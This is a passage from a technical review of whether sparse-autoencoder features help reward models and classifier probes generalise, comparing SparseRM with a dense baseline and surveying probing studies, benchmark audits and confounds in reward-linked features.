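Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average similarity was clearly higher for SparseRM's projections than for the full hidden states. Liu and colleagues found the same on PKU-SafeRLHF but show no result for TruthfulQA.

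A high similarity can mean that a representation has lost information. If a reward model turned every answer into the same vector, the similarity would be 1, and the model could not rank them. SparseRM's projections keep a lot of information about preferences, but the similarity score doesn't measure how much.

Similarity also rises if all answers share a large common part. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of an average vector, with squared length M, and an individual deviation, with squared length V. If the deviations are unrelated, the typical cosine similarity is about M / (M + V), which is 0.5 when M and V both equal 1. Projecting onto a set of directions that keeps half of M but only 7% of V raises the similarity to 0.5 / 0.57, or about 0.88. It rises because the projections contain relatively more of what all answers have in common, even though the answers themselves are no more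 alike.

SparseRM's selection probably favours such directions. A feature with a separation score of 0.41 must be active on at least 41% of the chosen answers. Each time it is active, it adds its direction to the reconstructed hidden state, so a frequently active feature also shapes the average hidden state. Random directions would roughly preserve the cosine similarity of the full hidden states, so the higher similarity comes from the choice of directions. But it may arise because these features are common rather than because they are reliable signs of preference. Subtracting the average vector before computing the similarities would remove this effect.

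The similarity should be compared with the distance between good and bad answers, because ranking depends on how large the shift between training and generated answers is relative to that distance. If the projections halved the distance between training and generated answers but cut the distance between chosen and rejected answers to a quarter, ranking would become harder.

Liu and colleagues also plotted both representations with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close. Chosen and rejected answers are more clearly separated in the plot of the projections. Some separation is expected, because Liu and colleagues selected directions along which chosen and rejected answers differ. They also marked as noisy the samples that SparseRM discards and DenseRM keeps. But they describe no independent labels for these samples, so the plot doesn't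 establish which reward model was right.

### Other possible reasons for a better policy

SparseRM's lead, if real, may come from its smaller input rather than from the SAE. DenseRM has about 14 times as many weights to fit with the same 1,000 pairs, assuming its head has the same hidden layer, so it may learn more accidental patterns. In that case, any method that reduces the hidden state from 3,584 numbers to 256 might help, such as projecting it onto random directions or onto principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

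Random directions were somewhat less accurate on held-out pairs, but Liu and colleagues didn't use them to train a policy. Their argument implies that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality, since DenseRM was as accurate as SparseRM but led to a worse policy. By that reasoning, random directions could filter generated pairs just as well despite their lower accuracy.

The two filters may also have discarded different numbers of pairs. A stricter filter leaves the policy with less training data, which could change the result even if it were no more accurate than the other filter.

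### Sparse probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether SAE features generalise better, using classification tasks instead of reward modelling. They assembled 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope*, as in SparseRM.

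For each dataset, the SAE classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The alternatives without an SAE were logistic regression on the hidden state, regression on its principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks a method using validation data and only then looks at the test result. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They avoided comparing the best SAE probe with the best alternative on test data, because that would favour whichever group had more candidates. When the validation data couldn't represent the test data, as with wrong labels or shifted texts, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

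| Condition | Range | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test texts | 8 datasets | Often worse |

On average, the SAE wasn't most helpful when labels were scarce, though one might expect it to be, because it has already learned its features from a huge amount of text. This result is relevant to SparseRM, which is meant for small datasets.

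The shifted datasets included translations, harder versions of two language tests, and lists in which altered names or cartoon characters replaced historical figures. One task was to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on the English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the feature on the phrase in 15 other languages. It was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

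The feature itself was at fault, not the choice of features. They also removed features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task, which raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

These probes take feature activations as input, as does SARM's head. SparseRM uses projections, which keep some signal even when a feature is inactive, so the "living room" result is weaker evidence against SparseRM than against SARM. The result may still not fully apply to SARM, because reward training can adapt the layers that produce its activations.

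Sparse features did do better on one dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of its labels seem to be wrong. When three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, a single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression on the hidden state. A feature learned without the training labels may therefore be less affected by their errors. But Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit on average when they corrupted labels at random.

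### The choice of baseline

Researchers at Anthropic earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. They compared probes on each feature's maximum activation over all tokens with probes on the maximum of each number in the hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking maximums of the hidden state works poorly, because its individual numbers have no particular meaning.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. Using maximum activations across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the alternatives included a probe that learns which tokens to weight most. A weak baseline may also explain why SAE features did so much better than averaged hidden states at detecting reworded answers in the Zürich study of reward models. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the probing work, reports that promising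 results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared after a serious search for a better baseline.

DenseRM may be a weak baseline. A dense head with stronger regularisation or fewer hidden units might have overfitted less, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any attempt to tune DenseRM.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to SparseRM's safety tasks. They trained probes on the hidden states of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect users with harmful intentions. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass the model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count.

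Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that had not appeared in training. They had expected sparse probes to do better on this test, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

The linear probe on the full hidden state had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. A single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half the gap to the full-state probe.

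Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the hidden states. The loss relative to the original states was 0.0018 on familiar test data but 0.048 on the new data, and still 0.039 after the additional chat training. So an SAE can discard information that makes almost no difference on held-out data but is needed after a shift. Liu and colleagues infer the reverse, because in their comparison the full hidden state does as well as the sparse features on held-out pairs but worse after the shift.

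The test is limited evidence about reward models because it involves classifying prompts, whereas a reward model compares answers. The dense probe was also so accurate that SAE features could at best have equalled it. SparseRM, moreover, projects the original hidden state onto 256 directions instead of using the SAE's reconstruction, so it loses only what lies outside those directions.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure, two of which would also apply to preferences. A concept like harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. An SAE may also have features for accidental patterns that are as clear as those for real ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favour the real ones. SparseRM's separation score would select features of either kind.

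### Random baselines

If SAE features generalised better because they match the concepts a language model uses, trained SAEs should clearly beat ones with random parts. The earlier experiments by Korznikov and colleagues seem to contradict this, though how strongly depends on the baseline.

The baseline that slightly outscored the trained SAE on causal editing has feature directions that are only partly random. Each direction can move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. It could therefore still capture a good deal of a real feature. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to one direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the first, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

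Baselines with entirely fixed directions or encoders did worse. They explained 58 to 60% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and their causal-editing scores were mostly around 0.6. But on sparse probing, the baseline with fixed directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the trained SAE. Sparse probing resembles SparseRM more than the other measures do, since both select features by their difference between two classes and train a classifier on them.

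The experiments on artificial data are more encouraging for SARM, which uses TopK. TopK was the only design that recovered many of the true features. It recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common and 43% when some were much rarer than others. The second case is more realistic, and there TopK found mainly the common features, so an SAE may lack a feature for something that rarely comes up but matters a great deal to people's preferences.

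Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs don't work.

### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Better benchmarks could settle whether a new SAE is more robust, but some existing ones are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection, by repeating each measurement with different random seeds, tracking scores during SAE training, and comparing several of the measures with the ground truth on synthetic data.

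Of the measures, spurious correlation removal addresses robustness most directly. A researcher trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data in which all doctors are men, then switches off the SAE features linked to the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that this score often fell as an SAE trained for longer. At the usual setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs also scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features of the artificial data. He recommends against using the measure. Targeted probe perturbation, which also involves switching off features, failed similar checks.

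The probing test based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable measure, which makes their negative results harder to dismiss as noise. But even this test did not reliably distinguish variants of the same SAE design. In a smaller probing test on artificial data, accuracy on single-feature tasks was over 99% with almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones varied from 0.56 to 0.79. High accuracy on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the features are right, and the same caution applies to SparseRM's 94% accuracy on held-out pairs.

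The audit also shows that single runs can be misleading. Chanin trained four similar SAEs three times each, and on several measures a different SAE scored best in each run. By his rule, two single measurements should differ by at least about 3.9 times the standard deviation estimated from five runs. SparseRM's 1.2-point lead on PKU-SafeRLHF would therefore count as reliable only if the standard deviation across repeated runs were no more than about 0.3 points.

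### Good reasoning and complete solutions

Features that separate good answers from bad ones may track something other than quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. Their data were solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5.

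The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. It is near 1 when they form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Keeping only the features that individually distinguished the two groups and mapping them onto a plane raised it to 0.79. Selecting features can therefore make groups look much more separate in a plot, which is also a concern for the t-SNE plots of SparseRM's projections.

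Nagilla and colleagues then checked what else distinguished the two groups. The good solutions were longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453, and 99% of them had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The table shows how well simple classifiers could tell the groups apart without using hidden states.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
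| Words and phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a completed reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

The study concludes that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, not how good its reasoning is. This may be slightly too strong, because the three signs of completeness reached only 0.70, with large variation between test splits (±0.20), and removing answer formatting hardly affected the word-based classifier. Some of the remaining signal could come from the subject of the problem or even the quality of the reasoning. But the study does establish that a feature isn't necessarily a reasoning feature just because it separates high-reward from low-reward text.

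A *Llama Scope* SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups by this measure, scoring 0.012. Its features may still contain information about the reward, because Nagilla and colleagues looked for visible clusters and did not train a reward head on the features. They trained their own SAE for only 500 steps and report single runs.

Nobody has run a comparable check on SparseRM, although its feature for concluding statements is a reason to do so. SparseRM uses the last token, and Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong there. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a punctuation feature had an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

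### The case for SAEs

The negative results concern the SAEs available in 2025 and 2026, and improved SAEs might generalise better. Training SAEs on chat data helped in tests by Smith and colleagues, who also see promise in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer designs gave only slightly better probing results, and the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss, which newer designs have reduced, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

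A stronger defence is that SAEs help people find things they weren't looking for. A probe needs labels for a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE finds its features without labels. Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training the probes, so an SAE contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect result. WIMHF also uses an SAE this way, to find unexpected preferences in feedback data.

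Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues took an ordinary logistic regression from the task with AI-written texts, ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. But such a classifier mixes patterns into one direction, while an SAE can separate them and often comes with published labels.

A developer could use this defence without computing the reward from SAE features. They could use an SAE to find a misleading pattern, correct the training pairs and then train a dense head on the corrected pairs.

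### Tests that would separate the explanations

SparseRM's lead over DenseRM has at least five possible explanations, which predict different results in further experiments.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Train each policy several times | The average lead is close to zero |
| Different amounts of data | Make both filters discard the same number of pairs | The lead disappears |
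| Fewer inputs to the head | Filter with 256 random directions or principal components | They do as well as SparseRM |
| Selection using preference pairs | Filter with the best 256 directions from a large random dictionary | These do as well as SparseRM, but unselected random directions don't |
| Features learned by the SAE | All of the above | SparseRM still leads |

Five runs of each policy, instead of one, would lower the difference needed from 3.9 standard deviations to about 1.5.

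Researchers could test more directly, without training a policy, whether SparseRM judges the policy's own answers more accurately than DenseRM, as claimed. They could have people or a much stronger model label a sample of the policy's answer pairs, then compare both reward models' judgements with those labels. If the reward models disagreed on 5% of pairs, about 1,000 labelled pairs would usually be enough to detect a 2-point difference in accuracy. Liu and colleagues could have run a simpler version by training both heads on one of their two labelled safety datasets and testing them on the other.

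Removing the pairs that are easy to judge from surface features would also help. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this to the training data for a reward model that doesn't use an SAE. They trained small networks on 220 simple text statistics for each prompt and 220 for each answer, then discarded the 40% of examples that these networks predicted best. If SparseRM still beat DenseRM on the harder pairs, its directions would probably be detecting more than length or standard refusal wording.
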